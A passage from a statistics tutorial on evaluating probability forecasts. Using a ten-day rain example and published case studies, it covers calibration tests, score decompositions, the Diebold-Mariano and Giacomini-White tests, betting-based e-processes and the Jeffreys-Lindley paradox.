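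| z for Brier | −1.63 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic total | 2.97 | 6.73 | 4.86 |
| Expected logarithmic total | 5.33 | 6.73 | 3.02 |
| z for logarithmic | −1.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

A positive z means that the forecaster scored worse than her own probabilities implied. The evaluator rejects none of the three. B's logarithmic total is more than twice A's, but B's own probabilities implied a bad score.

C's 0.98 on day 6, which was dry, did less harm than one might expect because C also said 0.9 or 0.1 on nine other days, and so expected about one miss among them. Two misses on those days would have scored worse than the single miss on day 6. Under C's own probabilities, the chance of a total at least as bad as the actual one is 0.24 for either score. If C had said 0.999 on day 6, z would have been 0.38 for the Brier score but 2.47 for the logarithmic score, and the logarithmic test would have rejected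 C. The z values differ because the weight on the gap at 0.999 is almost 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score.

A's values are negative because A scored better than expected. On each of the ten days, the outcome was the one A considered more likely. This is the best record that A's forecasts allow, and A gave it a probability of 0.051. A may be too cautious, or may have been lucky.

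(These exact probabilities assume that A and C would have made the same forecasts whatever the earlier weather. The record can't confirm that, so they don't satisfy the weak prequential principle, whereas the z values do.)

#### What these tests miss

The weight 1 − 2p in Spiegelhalter's test is zero at p = 0.5, so the test can't detect miscalibration in a forecaster who always says 0.5. Her Brier score is 0.25 every day, exactly as she expects, even if it rains every day for a year.

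Other faults cancel out in one test but not in the other. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2 on 100 days and 0.8 on another 100. If it rains on 30 days in the first group and 70 in the second, she is overconfident. The gaps sum to zero, so the unweighted z is 0, but Spiegelhalter's z is 3.54. If it rains on 30 and 90 days instead, she understates the chance of rain in both groups, and the unweighted z is 3.54 while Spiegelhalter's is 0. An evaluator who runs only one of the tests should choose the one that detects the fault he is worried about. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) makes the same point about calibration tests in general, which can disagree on the same data because they are sensitive to different faults.

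*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) raises two objections to Spiegelhalter's test. The first is that it assumes independence, a problem the martingale argument removes. The second is that its null hypothesis, perfect prediction, is unrealistic, so large samples will lead to rejection without showing how good the forecasts are. This second objection applies to every test in this section. If B always says 0.6 and the true chance is 0.62, the evaluator has about an even chance of rejecting B after 2,300 days, although the error worsens B's expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Lai and colleagues prefer to estimate the average loss between the forecasts and the unknown true probabilities, with a confidence interval.

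### Splitting a score into calibration and resolution

As B showed, a forecaster can be calibrated but useless. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster always says 50%, and another has a crystal ball and always correctly says 0% or 100%. Both are calibrated, overall and for each probability they state. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two such forecasters by Brier score, which is 1/4 for the first and 0 for the second.

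A proper score separates them because its average contains more than calibration. Suppose that it rains with frequency r on the days for which the forecaster says p. Her average penalty on those days is H(r) + d(p, r), the entropy plus the divergence. Now let r̄ be the overall frequency of rain. Someone who always says r̄ has an average penalty of H(r̄), and on the days in question that penalty is H(r) + d(r̄, r). Averaging over all days and combining the two expressions gives

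average score = average of d(p, r) − average of d(r̄, r) + H(r̄).

The first term is miscalibration. The second is resolution, or discrimination, which measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's groups of days differ from the overall frequency. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the weather. Allan Murphy published this split in 1973 for the Brier score, where the divergences are squared differences and the uncertainty is r̄(1 − r̄). The same three-term split holds for every proper rule.

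The formula requires the frequency r for each forecast, but forecasters rarely state the same probability often enough for a reliable estimate. Evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, as Brier did. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that the results are sensitive to the choice of bins. Murphy's formula is also no longer exact if a bin contains different forecasts. Isotonic regression is more stable. It fits the best never-decreasing curve from forecasts to frequencies. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recommend a straight line instead, because isotonic regression is prone to overfitting. With either fit, miscalibration is the improvement in the score from replacing the forecasts with the fitted values.

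| Forecaster | Fitted curve | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Isotonic | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.073 |
| A | Straight line | 0.037 | 0.204 | 0.240 | 0.073 |
| B | Either | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| C | Isotonic | 0.019 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.105 |
| C | Straight line | 0.005 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 0.105 |

B has perfect calibration and no resolution. C is better calibrated than A under both methods, but A has the better score because it separated the wet days from the dry ones perfectly. A is miscalibrated because it gave rain probabilities of 0.6 to 0.9 on days that all turned out wet.

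Ten days are too few to take these figures literally. Isotonic regression turns A's forecasts into 0s and 1s that match the weather exactly, and the straight line turns a forecast of 0.9 into 1.20, which is impossible for a probability. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show some miscalibration, because the fitted curve follows chance variation in the record.

#### When the best forecast fails the test

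Dimitriadis and Puke found a conflict between scores and calibration tests in a much longer record, daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. They compared three ways to forecast the 1% quantile of the next day's return, a standard measure of a bank's risk. HAR uses price movements within each day, GARCH uses a standard volatility model, and historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the previous 250 trading days. They compared the forecasts by quantile score and tested calibration with the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the line has intercept 0 and slope 1.

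| Method | Calibration p-value | Average score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The uncertainty term is 5.579 for all three methods. A regulator who relied on the calibration test would reject the two best methods and accept the worst, which reacts slowly when a crisis begins. Dimitriadis and Puke consider this a real risk because current banking rules rely on calibration tests.

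They also re-examined the surveys of expected US inflation in which Patton had found no significant difference in accuracy. Professional forecasters and consumers were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at distinguishing high inflation from low.

#### Stronger forms of calibration

An evaluator can make calibration more demanding by checking it on more test sets. In Dawid's example, the forecaster who always says 50% fails when the evaluator looks only at odd-numbered days. The strongest version allows every test set that can be computed from the information available to the forecaster. Two forecasters who use only that information and pass every such check must eventually agree, so in the long run the record almost completely determines the right forecasts.

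This is less useful in practice than it might seem, because it describes a limit, and Oakes's example shows that no method can be guaranteed to reach it. The right forecasts also depend on the information available. A forecaster who knows only past rainfall can be fully calibrated relative to that information, and another who also knows the wind and temperature can be calibrated with different, sharper forecasts. On days when the first forecasts 40%, the second's forecasts vary but average 40% in the long run. A calibration test can show whether a forecaster has used her information properly, but not whether she has enough of it.

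### Forecasts of a quantity

When the forecast is a continuous distribution, as for temperature, an evaluator can use the probability integral transform, u = F(y), which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome y. For the earlier forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 23 gives u = 0.933.

If the forecasts are valid, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since an outcome has a 10% chance of falling in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution, and the same chance for every other tenth. This holds every day whatever happened before, so the values are also independent. As with the z test, the evaluator doesn't need to know the forecaster's full model. In a histogram of the values, too many near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts are too narrow, too many in the middle mean they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

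*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses several formal tests because each is sensitive to different faults. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions, and the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails. Berkowitz's test converts the values to a normal scale and jointly checks whether they have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation between successive days. Dependence between days can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the histogram. For example, if warm days come in runs and a forecaster issues the same long-run distribution every day, the values are uniform overall, but high values tend to follow high values.

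For an ensemble forecast, the evaluator records the rank of the outcome among the model runs. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that neither a flat histogram of these ranks nor a match between the ensemble's spread and its typical error is enough to show that the ensemble is reliable.

For forecasters who publish only intervals, *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) tests calibration by counting how often the outcome falls in each of the separate regions that the intervals define. The test needs no second forecaster. A forecaster who gives 50% and 90% intervals claims probabilities of 0.5 for the inner interval, 0.4 for the rest of the outer one and 0.1 for everything outside. Suppose 6 of 20 outcomes fall in the inner interval, 8 in the rest of the outer one and 6 outside. If the alternative hypothesis puts a uniform prior on the three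 probabilities, the Bayes factor is 3.6 against calibration.

Forecasters also revise their forecasts of a single event. On Monday, a meteorologist might give a 30% chance of rain for Saturday, then raise it to 50% on Wednesday and 60% on Friday. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) shows that such a sequence is calibrated only if the forecasts form a martingale, meaning that each forecast is the expected value of the next. One upward drift doesn't prove that her forecasts are miscalibrated. But if they usually keep moving in the direction of the first revision, she is reacting too slowly to new information, and Wilkinson and Ferro's test can detect this over many events.

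## Testing whether one forecaster scores better than another

Calibration tests judge one forecaster at a time, and the S&P 500 comparison showed that they can reject the better of two. To choose between forecasters, an evaluator needs to compare their scores directly. Even if two forecasters are equally good, one will have the lower average score on any record, so the evaluator also needs to know whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

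### The procedure on the ten-day record

The frequentist procedure has five steps.

1. Collect the occasions that both forecasters forecast.
2. Score both forecasts on each occasion with the same proper rule, and subtract one penalty from the other. This gives the differences d₁, …, dₙ.
3. Average the differences to get d̄.
4. Estimate the standard error of d̄, allowing for dependence between occasions.
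5. Divide d̄ by its standard error to get t. In a long record, a t beyond ±1.96 rejects equal performance at the 5% level.

For A and B, the daily differences in logarithmic score are the logarithms in the Bayes factor table, so their total of 3.758 is the log Bayes factor. Their mean is 0.376 and their standard deviation is 0.254. If we ignore dependence for now, the standard error is 0.254/√10 = 0.080, and t = 0.376/0.080 = 4.68. With ten differences, the 5% threshold rises to 2.26, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

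| Comparison | Score | Mean difference | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better than B | Logarithmic | 0.376 | 0.080 | 4.68 |
| A better than B | Brier | 0.167 | 0.037 | 4.57 |
| C better than B | Logarithmic | 0.187 | 0.359 | 0.52 |
| C better than B | Brier | 0.135 | 0.087 | 1.55 |
| A better than C | Logarithmic | 0.189 | 0.359 | 0.53 |
| A better than C | Brier | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.37 |

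The test shows that A is better than B but can't separate C from either of them, because of C's miss on day 6. C beat B on each of the other nine days, and those days alone give t = 8.0 on the logarithmic score and 6.5 on the Brier score. Day 6 lowers the mean difference, but it raises the standard error even more, since it accounts for 87% of the squared variation in the logarithmic differences.

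If C had forecast 0.999 on day 6, B would have had the better logarithmic total, but t would have been only −0.17. As C's forecast approaches certainty, the Bayes factor against C grows without limit, but t approaches −1 without passing it, because one huge difference raises the mean and the standard error in the same proportion.

Ten days are far too few for real use. The threshold relies on a normal approximation, and a single day can decide the result.

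### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists know this procedure as the Diebold–Mariano test. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed it for almost any measure of loss, and for forecast errors that may be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated with the other forecaster's errors. The null hypothesis is

E(dₜ) = 0,

so the two forecasters have the same expected penalty. The test needs no model of how either forecaster works, which means that it can compare a survey with a financial market, or an expert with a proprietary system.

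Diebold (2012) states the assumptions in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. The differences between the two forecasters' penalties must have the same mean at every time, a finite variance above zero, and a covariance between any two days that depends only on how far apart the days are. The penalties themselves need not meet these conditions. A stormy year may raise both forecasters' penalties, but the increase cancels if it is the same for both.

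Lai and colleagues correctly point out that Diebold's stated conditions are not enough for the normal approximation, which also needs something like dependence that fades as days get further apart. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether d is +1 every day or −1 every day. Diebold's conditions all hold and the expected difference is zero, but the average is +1 or −1 however long the record.

The standard error comes from the long-run variance,

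V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …),

where γⱼ is the estimated covariance between differences j days apart and the weights wⱼ cut off or shrink the distant terms. The standard error of d̄ is √(V/n). Positive dependence makes V larger than γ₀. If the correlation between successive differences is 0.5 and halves with each further day, V is three times γ₀, and an evaluator who ignores it will reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

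The correction for dependence between days needs a long record. For A and B on the logarithmic score, the correlation between score differences on successive days is −0.51. Including γ₁ at full weight gives V = γ₀(1 − 1.02), which is negative, so t can't be computed. Giving it half weight gives t = 7.05. It isn't credible that the dependence strengthens the evidence for A that much, because ten days are too few to estimate a correlation accurately.

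The assumption of a constant mean also matters. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu studied what happens when the expected difference drifts over time but averages zero. The drift then affects the formula for V as strong dependence would, and V becomes too large. In a long record the test almost never rejects a true null hypothesis, but it can also miss real differences.

### Logarithmic scores and weighted regions

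Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, applied the same approach to forecasts of a whole distribution. If f and g are the two forecast densities, the null hypothesis is

E[ln f(Y) − ln g(Y)] = 0.

This means that the two forecasts have the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, as Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) explain in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*. The unknown true density appears in both divergences and cancels in the difference. The t of 4.68 for A over B is this test's statistic in its simplest form, without a correction for dependence.

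Amisano and Giacomini also let the evaluator multiply each difference by a weight w(Y) that depends on the outcome, so that a bank could concentrate on large losses. This can favor the worse forecast, as can any evaluation that scores only the extreme occasions. Diks and colleagues compared a standard normal forecast with a Student t forecast that had the same variance but fatter tails. The Student t density is higher everywhere below about −2.5, so if the evaluator counts only outcomes below that point, the Student t forecast always scores higher, even when the normal forecast is exactly right. At an outcome of −3, it scores 0.547 higher.

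A significant t from this test may therefore mean only that one forecast puts more probability in the tail. Diks and colleagues remove the bias by scoring every occasion and treating all outcomes outside the region of interest as a single category.

### Predicting who will do better

Two forecasters can have equal average scores and still differ in a useful way. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is 0.02 lower than the other's every winter day and 0.02 higher every summer day. The Diebold–Mariano null hypothesis of equal expected scores is true over the year, but using the first forecaster in winter and the second in summer gives a better average score than using either one all year.

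Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, a working paper that they published in 2006, therefore test

E(dₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t) = 0, for every t.

Under this null hypothesis, nothing known today helps to predict which forecaster will have the lower penalty tomorrow. This is much stricter than requiring equal average penalties. For the Brier score and two forecasts a and b, the expected difference in penalty is (b − a)(a + b − 2q), where q is the chance of rain given everything known. It is zero only if a = b or q is halfway between them. For A and B, q would have to be 0.7 on day 1, 0.45 on day 2, 0.65 on day 3, and so on. Almost no two real forecasters satisfy this every day, so the full null hypothesis is nearly always false.

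The test can detect this only through the information the evaluator chooses to examine. She picks a list h of quantities known the day before, such as the constant 1, the season or the latest score difference, and multiplies each day's score difference by each of them. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the statistic is n times the R² from regressing the number 1 on these products, with no intercept and without subtracting means. If the null hypothesis is true and the record is long, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as h has entries.

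If h contains the constant 1 and the previous day's score difference, comparing A and B on the logarithmic score over days 2 to 10 gives a statistic of 6.67, above the 5% threshold of 5.99. With the constant alone, the statistic is 6.31, so the rejection comes from A's better average, and the previous day's difference adds almost nothing.

The test can miss a real pattern if h is poorly chosen, and including many irrelevant quantities in h weakens it. After a rejection, Giacomini and White suggest regressing the differences on h and choosing the forecaster with the lower predicted penalty for the next occasion. They tried the method on eight US macroeconomic series, comparing several ways of forecasting from 146 monthly variables. For the four price indexes, they could not distinguish the performance of the elaborate methods from that of a simple forecast based on the index's own past. For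 the four measures of real activity, a Bayesian method that shrinks the coefficients towards a simple model did best.

### An interval for the days in the record

Lai and colleagues again prefer a confidence interval to a test. For a yes-or-no event, they consider

Δ = the average over the n days of E(dᵢ | everything known before day i).

The null hypothesis for their interval is Δ = 0. It concerns only the days in the record, so they don't need to assume that the weather or the forecasters behave the same way throughout.

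Their interval uses the fact that each dᵢ can take only two values, one if it rains and one if it doesn't. Let δᵢ be the first minus the second, and qᵢ the actual chance of rain. Then dᵢ differs from its expected value by δᵢ(yᵢ − qᵢ), which has variance δᵢ²qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). As with the gaps in the calibration tests, the variances add even if the days depend on one another. Nobody knows qᵢ, but qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is never more than ¼. A cautious 95% interval is therefore

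d̄ ± 1.96 √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / (2n).

For the Brier score, δᵢ is twice the difference between the two forecasts. For the logarithmic score, it is the difference between their log odds.

| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A better than B | −0.037 to 0.789 | −0.0005 to 0.334 |
| C better than B | −0.518 to 0.892 | −0.100 to 0.370 |
| A better than C | −0.340 to 0.718 | −0.117 to 0.181 |

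Every interval includes zero, even the two for A and B, where t was above 4.5. The intervals are wide partly because they allow for the worst case, but the t-test is also flawed on this record. On day 8, A said 0.1, B said 0.6, and the day was dry, so A gained 0.811. If it had rained, A would have lost 1.792. The t-test estimates its standard error from the observed outcomes, which include no such losses because A was on the right side of 0.5 every day. If A's probabilities were exactly right, the standard error of the mean logarithmic difference would be 0.151, nearly twice the 0.080 in the t-test.

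The interval can be narrower if the evaluator can group events that have the same probability, as banks do when they sort loans by risk. The frequency in each group then gives an estimate of q(1 − q). If the probabilities within a group differ, this estimate tends to be too large, which makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow.

### Rain forecasts for Queens

Lai and colleagues applied their interval to US National Weather Service forecasts of rain in Queens, New York, for the 663 days from June 8, 2007 to March 31, 2009. The service forecast each day's rain up to seven days ahead. To test whether the forecasts improved with each day's reduction in lead time, Lai and colleagues compared the Brier scores of neighbouring lead times on the same days.

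| Days ahead | Mean Brier score | Increase from one day shorter | Margin of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | | |
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.021 | ±0.010 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.012 | ±0.011 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.020 | ±0.012 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.010 | ±0.011 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.015 | ±0.011 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.007 | ±0.010 |

The score gets worse with every extra day of lead time, and four of the six intervals exclude zero. The other two, for five days against four and seven against six, barely include it. The service surely had no less information at four days than at five, so 663 days are probably too few to establish a difference of 0.01 with such a conservative interval. The margin of 0.010 for the first comparison implies that the forecast typically changed by about 13 percentage points between two days ahead and one.

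The overlap between forecasts made several days ahead doesn't complicate the standard error here, as it normally would, because Δ is conditional on everything known on the eve of each day, including the weather since the forecast was made. The drawback is that the interval doesn't measure how much another 663 days would differ from these.

### Forecasts and models

Researchers often use the Diebold–Mariano test to choose between statistical models. They fit each model to the early part of a data set, forecast the rest step by step, and test the difference in scores. The test can be unreliable when one model contains the other, as the earlier bias model of a temperature forecast's errors contains the no-bias model. If there is no bias, the bias model's estimate approaches zero as data accumulate, and the two models' forecasts converge. The variance of the score differences then shrinks to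 zero, which violates one of the test's assumptions, and t need not follow a normal distribution.

Giacomini and White avoid this by fitting the models to a moving window of fixed length, so the estimates never converge. They then compare forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, its estimation procedure and its window. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true bias is 0.1. With a 50-day window, the expected squared error is 1.02 for the bias model and 1.01 for the no-bias model. The no-bias model is false but forecasts better, because the other model's estimate is noisy. It is therefore the better choice for forecasting tomorrow, but not for learning whether a bias exists. The approach excludes methods that learn from all past data, such as the Bayesian learning model in the rain example.

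Diebold objected to using the test to compare models. It was intended for comparing forecasts, he wrote, and there are better tools for comparing models that use the full sample, including the F-test, AIC, BIC and the Bayes factor. Setting aside early data loses power. It also protects against overfitting less than people assume, since a researcher can try several places to split the data and report the most favourable result.

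Diebold's objection is sound for the practice he describes, but he draws too sharp a contrast between the marginal likelihood and out-of-sample forecasting. Dawid's derivation showed that the marginal likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead forecasts, starting with the first observation. The usual out-of-sample comparison leaves out the early forecasts and, in most cases, uses plug-in estimates. Diebold accepts that forecasts over past periods can show when a model does well, for example in recessions, if the researcher uses the data available at the time, not later revisions.

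### Practical errors

The simplest error is comparing forecasters on different questions. Suppose C had declined to forecast day 6. On the remaining nine days, C's mean logarithmic score is better than A's by 0.168 (t = 3.80). Restricting both forecasters to the same days, as the procedure requires, doesn't solve this problem, because C's choice determined which days count. A tournament organiser can require a forecast for every question, or fill the gaps with a default forecast announced beforehand.

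Scores are also hard to compare between forecasters in different places. In a 1994 study of rain forecasts for 20 US cities, Robert Winkler found a correlation of 0.87 between a city's Brier score and its average frequency of rain, so the score mostly reflected the climate. The correlation was 0.76 for ordinary skill scores and 0.44 for a proper skill score that Winkler designed to measure each forecast against the local frequency.

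Overlapping forecasts can contain less information than their number suggests. If a forecaster predicts the total rainfall of the next seven days and issues a new forecast every day, successive forecasts share six days of weather. If the score differences are correlated in proportion to the days they share, 70 daily forecasts carry about as much information as ten forecasts for separate weeks. For forecasts made h steps ahead, the long-run variance should include covariances at lags up to at least h − 1.

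Low power is harder to fix. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.30 every day, and one forecaster says 0.30 while the other says 0.35. The expected Brier difference is only 0.0025 a day, so an evaluator needs about 2,600 days, or seven years, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. A result that isn't significant after 100 days is almost no help in judging whether the forecasters are equally good. The choice of score also affects power. If the ten-day means and standard deviations for C and B were the true ones, the evaluator would need about 33 days with the Brier score and 290 with the logarithmic score.

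Because of that difference, evaluators may be tempted to try several scores and report the one that gives a significant result. Each extra score is another chance to reject a true null hypothesis, and the scores may disagree on which forecaster is better, so the evaluator should choose the score before seeing the outcomes. Checking t every day and stopping once it passes 1.96 also makes a false rejection more likely. An evaluator who wants to stop early this way needs a test that is valid at any stopping time.

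Comparing many forecasters makes a false positive more likely. If 20 forecasters are all exactly as good as a benchmark, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one differs significantly from it at the 5% level is 64%. Diebold points to two remedies. Halbert White's "reality check" uses simulation to test whether the best of many forecasters beats the benchmark, allowing for the number tried. The model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason is a set of forecasters that contains the best one with a chosen probability. When the record is short, the set may include nearly all of them.

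## How Bayes factors and tests on scores are related

An evaluator who checks a forecasting record every day needs a test that stays valid no matter when she stops. The likelihood ratio between two forecasters provides one, because it equals the factor by which a gambler's money would grow if she bet according to one forecaster's probabilities at the other's odds. This betting interpretation also helps explain why a Bayes factor and a t-test on the same scores can disagree.

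### Betting at a forecaster's own odds

Dawid and Vovk describe a game in which a forecaster states a probability p of rain each evening and must trade tickets at that price. Each ticket costs £p and pays £1 if it rains. The forecaster considers the price fair because she expects a ticket to pay £p on average. A gambler starts with £1 and may buy or sell any number of tickets, as long as there is no risk of going into debt. Buying H tickets changes the gambler's capital by H(y − p), where y is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one.

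Let B be the forecaster, so that every ticket costs £0.60, and let the gambler trust A. Write a and b for the two forecasts and K for her capital. She buys

H = K(a − b) / (b(1 − b))

tickets, and sells if the number is negative. Her capital becomes Ka/b if it rains and K(1 − a)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. On day 1, when A says 0.8, she spends £0.50 on 0.833 tickets, it rains, and she ends the day with £1.33. On day 2, when A says 0.3, she sells 1.667 tickets for £1.00, it stays dry, and she has £2.33. These amounts match the running Bayes factor for A against B, and after ten days she has £42.90. The logarithm of her capital is A's lead over B in total logarithmic score.

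Dawid and Vovk note that every betting strategy that starts with £1 and avoids debt has this form. Buying H tickets implies a probability a = b + Hb(1 − b)/K, so a gambler who makes money from B is in effect a rival forecaster with a better logarithmic score.

### Ville's inequality

If B's probabilities are right, the gambler's capital is a martingale. Her expected capital tomorrow is b × Ka/b + (1 − b) × K(1 − a)/(1 − b), which equals K, her capital today. In 1939 Jean Ville used this property to put an upper bound on the probability that her capital ever becomes large.

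Choose a target c, and suppose that she stops betting on the day her capital first reaches it. Not betting is also a fair bet, so her expected capital on any later day n is still £1. On day n she has at least c if she has reached the target, and otherwise she has at least zero. Therefore

1 ≥ c × P(her capital reaches c by day n),

and the probability is at most 1/c. The limit is the same for every n, so it also holds for the chance of ever reaching c. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, state the inequality in a form that also covers a gambler who throws some of her money away.

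Dawid and Vovk suggest 1 divided by the gambler's maximum capital as a measure of mismatch between forecasts and outcomes. An evaluator can read it like a p-value, because if the forecaster is right, the chance that it ever falls to 0.05 or lower is at most 0.05. The gambler's capital is an example of an e-process, a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever one stops. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) explains that when the null hypothesis is a single probability distribution, a betting strategy can reproduce the test from any e-process.

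With A's forecasts, the capital peaks at 42.9 on day 10, so the measure of mismatch is 1/42.9 = 0.023. With C's, the capital grows by a factor of 1.5 on each wet day and 2.25 on each dry day through day 5, when it reaches 17.1. C's miss on day 6 multiplies the capital by 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, leaving 0.85, and it then recovers to 6.5 by day 10. The measure of mismatch for C is 1/17.1 = 0.059. The evaluator may still quote 0.059 as a p-value on day 10, because Ville's inequality applies to the maximum capital. But she can't describe the evidence as 17.1 to 1, because the capital has since fallen to 6.5.

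This flexibility makes the test conservative. If A would have made the same forecasts whatever the weather, the chance under B's probabilities of reaching 42.9 within ten days is 0.0020. Ville's figure is more than ten times larger because it has to hold for every betting strategy and a record of any length.

### Two null hypotheses for the same record

The t-statistics for the logarithmic scores were 4.68 for A against B and 0.52 for C against B. The betting test and the t-test have different null hypotheses, and only the betting test remains valid if the evaluator can stop at any time. To separate these effects, the next table includes the weighted calibration test, which has the same null hypothesis as the betting test but assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of days in advance. Each day's weight is the difference between the rival's and B's log odds of rain, so the numerator is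 the log Bayes factor minus its expected value under B's forecasts. The p-values are one-sided.

| Null hypothesis | Test | A against B | C against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's probabilities are right | Betting | 0.023 | 0.059 |
| B's probabilities are right | Weighted calibration | 0.003 (z = 2.78) | 0.025 (z = 1.96) |
| B and the rival have equal expected scores | t-test | 0.0006 (t = 4.68) | 0.31 (t = 0.52) |

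For C, the choice of null hypothesis matters far more than the choice between testing by betting and testing over a fixed number of days. If B is right, nobody should be able to pick out the wet days, yet C was on the correct side of 0.5 on nine days out of ten, which is evidence against B. These results don't show whether C would keep scoring better than B. C gained 4.87 on B over nine days and lost 3.00 on the other, and ten days are too few to show how often such losses will occur.

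The t-test measures a lead against the variation in the daily differences, but a Bayes factor doesn't take that variation into account. Suppose a fourth forecaster had said 0.72 on every wet day and 0.52 on every dry day. The daily factor against B would always be 1.2, and the Bayes factor would be 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2, close to C's 6.5. The ten daily differences would be identical, so their standard deviation would be zero and t would be infinite. The Bayes factor doesn't need an estimate of the variation because each hypothesis already specifies the probability of every record.

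The t-test's null hypothesis can also be true when the other is false. In the earlier example, one forecaster always says 0.4, the other always says 0.6, and the true chance of rain is 0.5. Their expected scores are equal, so the t-test's null hypothesis is true. If a gambler bets on 0.4 at the odds of the forecaster who says 0.6, her capital passes 20 once there have been eight more dry days than wet ones, which is certain to happen eventually. She then rejects 0.6. Another gambler, betting the other way, will eventually reject 0.4. Both rejections are correct, but neither shows that one forecaster is better than the other.

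### When a small p-value goes with a Bayes factor for the null

For a long record, a significance test can reject a fixed forecaster even though the Bayes factor favours it. Harold Jeffreys noticed this conflict in 1939, and Dennis Lindley emphasised in 1957 how large it could be. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

Take the earlier models of a temperature forecast's errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The fixed forecaster always says that the mean error is zero. The learning forecaster starts with a standard normal prior on the mean and updates it every day. After n days, if the average error is z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor for the fixed forecaster is

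√(1 + n) × exp(−½z² n/(n + 1)).

With n = 10,000 and z = 2.5, the average error is 0.025 degrees and the p-value is 0.012, so a test at the 5% level rejects the fixed forecaster. But the Bayes factor is 100 × 0.044 = 4.4 in the fixed forecaster's favour. The next table keeps z at 2.5, and therefore the p-value at 0.012, as n increases.

| Days | Average error (degrees) | Bayes factor for the fixed forecaster |
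|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 44 |

The logarithmic scores explain the growth. Over 10,000 days, the learning forecaster gains 3.1 by adjusting to the average error but loses 4.6 because she had to learn it. The gain depends almost entirely on z, but the loss keeps growing with the number of days, as it did for the learning model of rain.

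The p-value is the probability that an unbiased forecast would produce an average error at least this far from zero, here about 1 in 80. The Bayes factor compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the whole record. The learning forecaster began by treating errors of around a degree as quite plausible, and an average error of 0.025 fits that expectation much worse than it fits zero. Neither the p-value nor the Bayes factor measures how large the bias is or whether it matters.

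*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) separates the Bayes factor into two parts. The first is the factor by which a forecaster who had known to say 0.025 from the start would have beaten the fixed one, e^3.125 = 22.8, which depends only on z. The second is the Ockham factor, here 1/100, which is the penalty for spreading the prior over many other values. Someone with a good reason to expect a bias of about 0.025 beforehand should have used a narrower prior, and the Bayes factor would then have agreed more closely with the p-value.

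Some statisticians have looked for a prior that removes the conflict. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, and shows that the Bayes factor then no longer depends on it. Giving the bias a prior standard deviation of 1/√n is a crude way to get a similar effect. With z = 2.5, the Bayes factor is then 3.4 in favour of a bias, whatever the value of n. But the forecaster would have to know how many days the record will last before making her first forecast, so this prior doesn't describe anyone who forecasts from day to day.

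*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) disputes that the conflict is real, because z can't stay at a fixed value while n grows. In a single record, z fluctuates if there is no bias and grows like √n if there is one. If the true bias is 0.025 degrees, the learning forecaster takes the lead on average after about 13,600 days, and the two methods then agree. This removes the paradox in the limit, but an evaluator with 10,000 days and a z of 2.5 still has to choose between the two answers.

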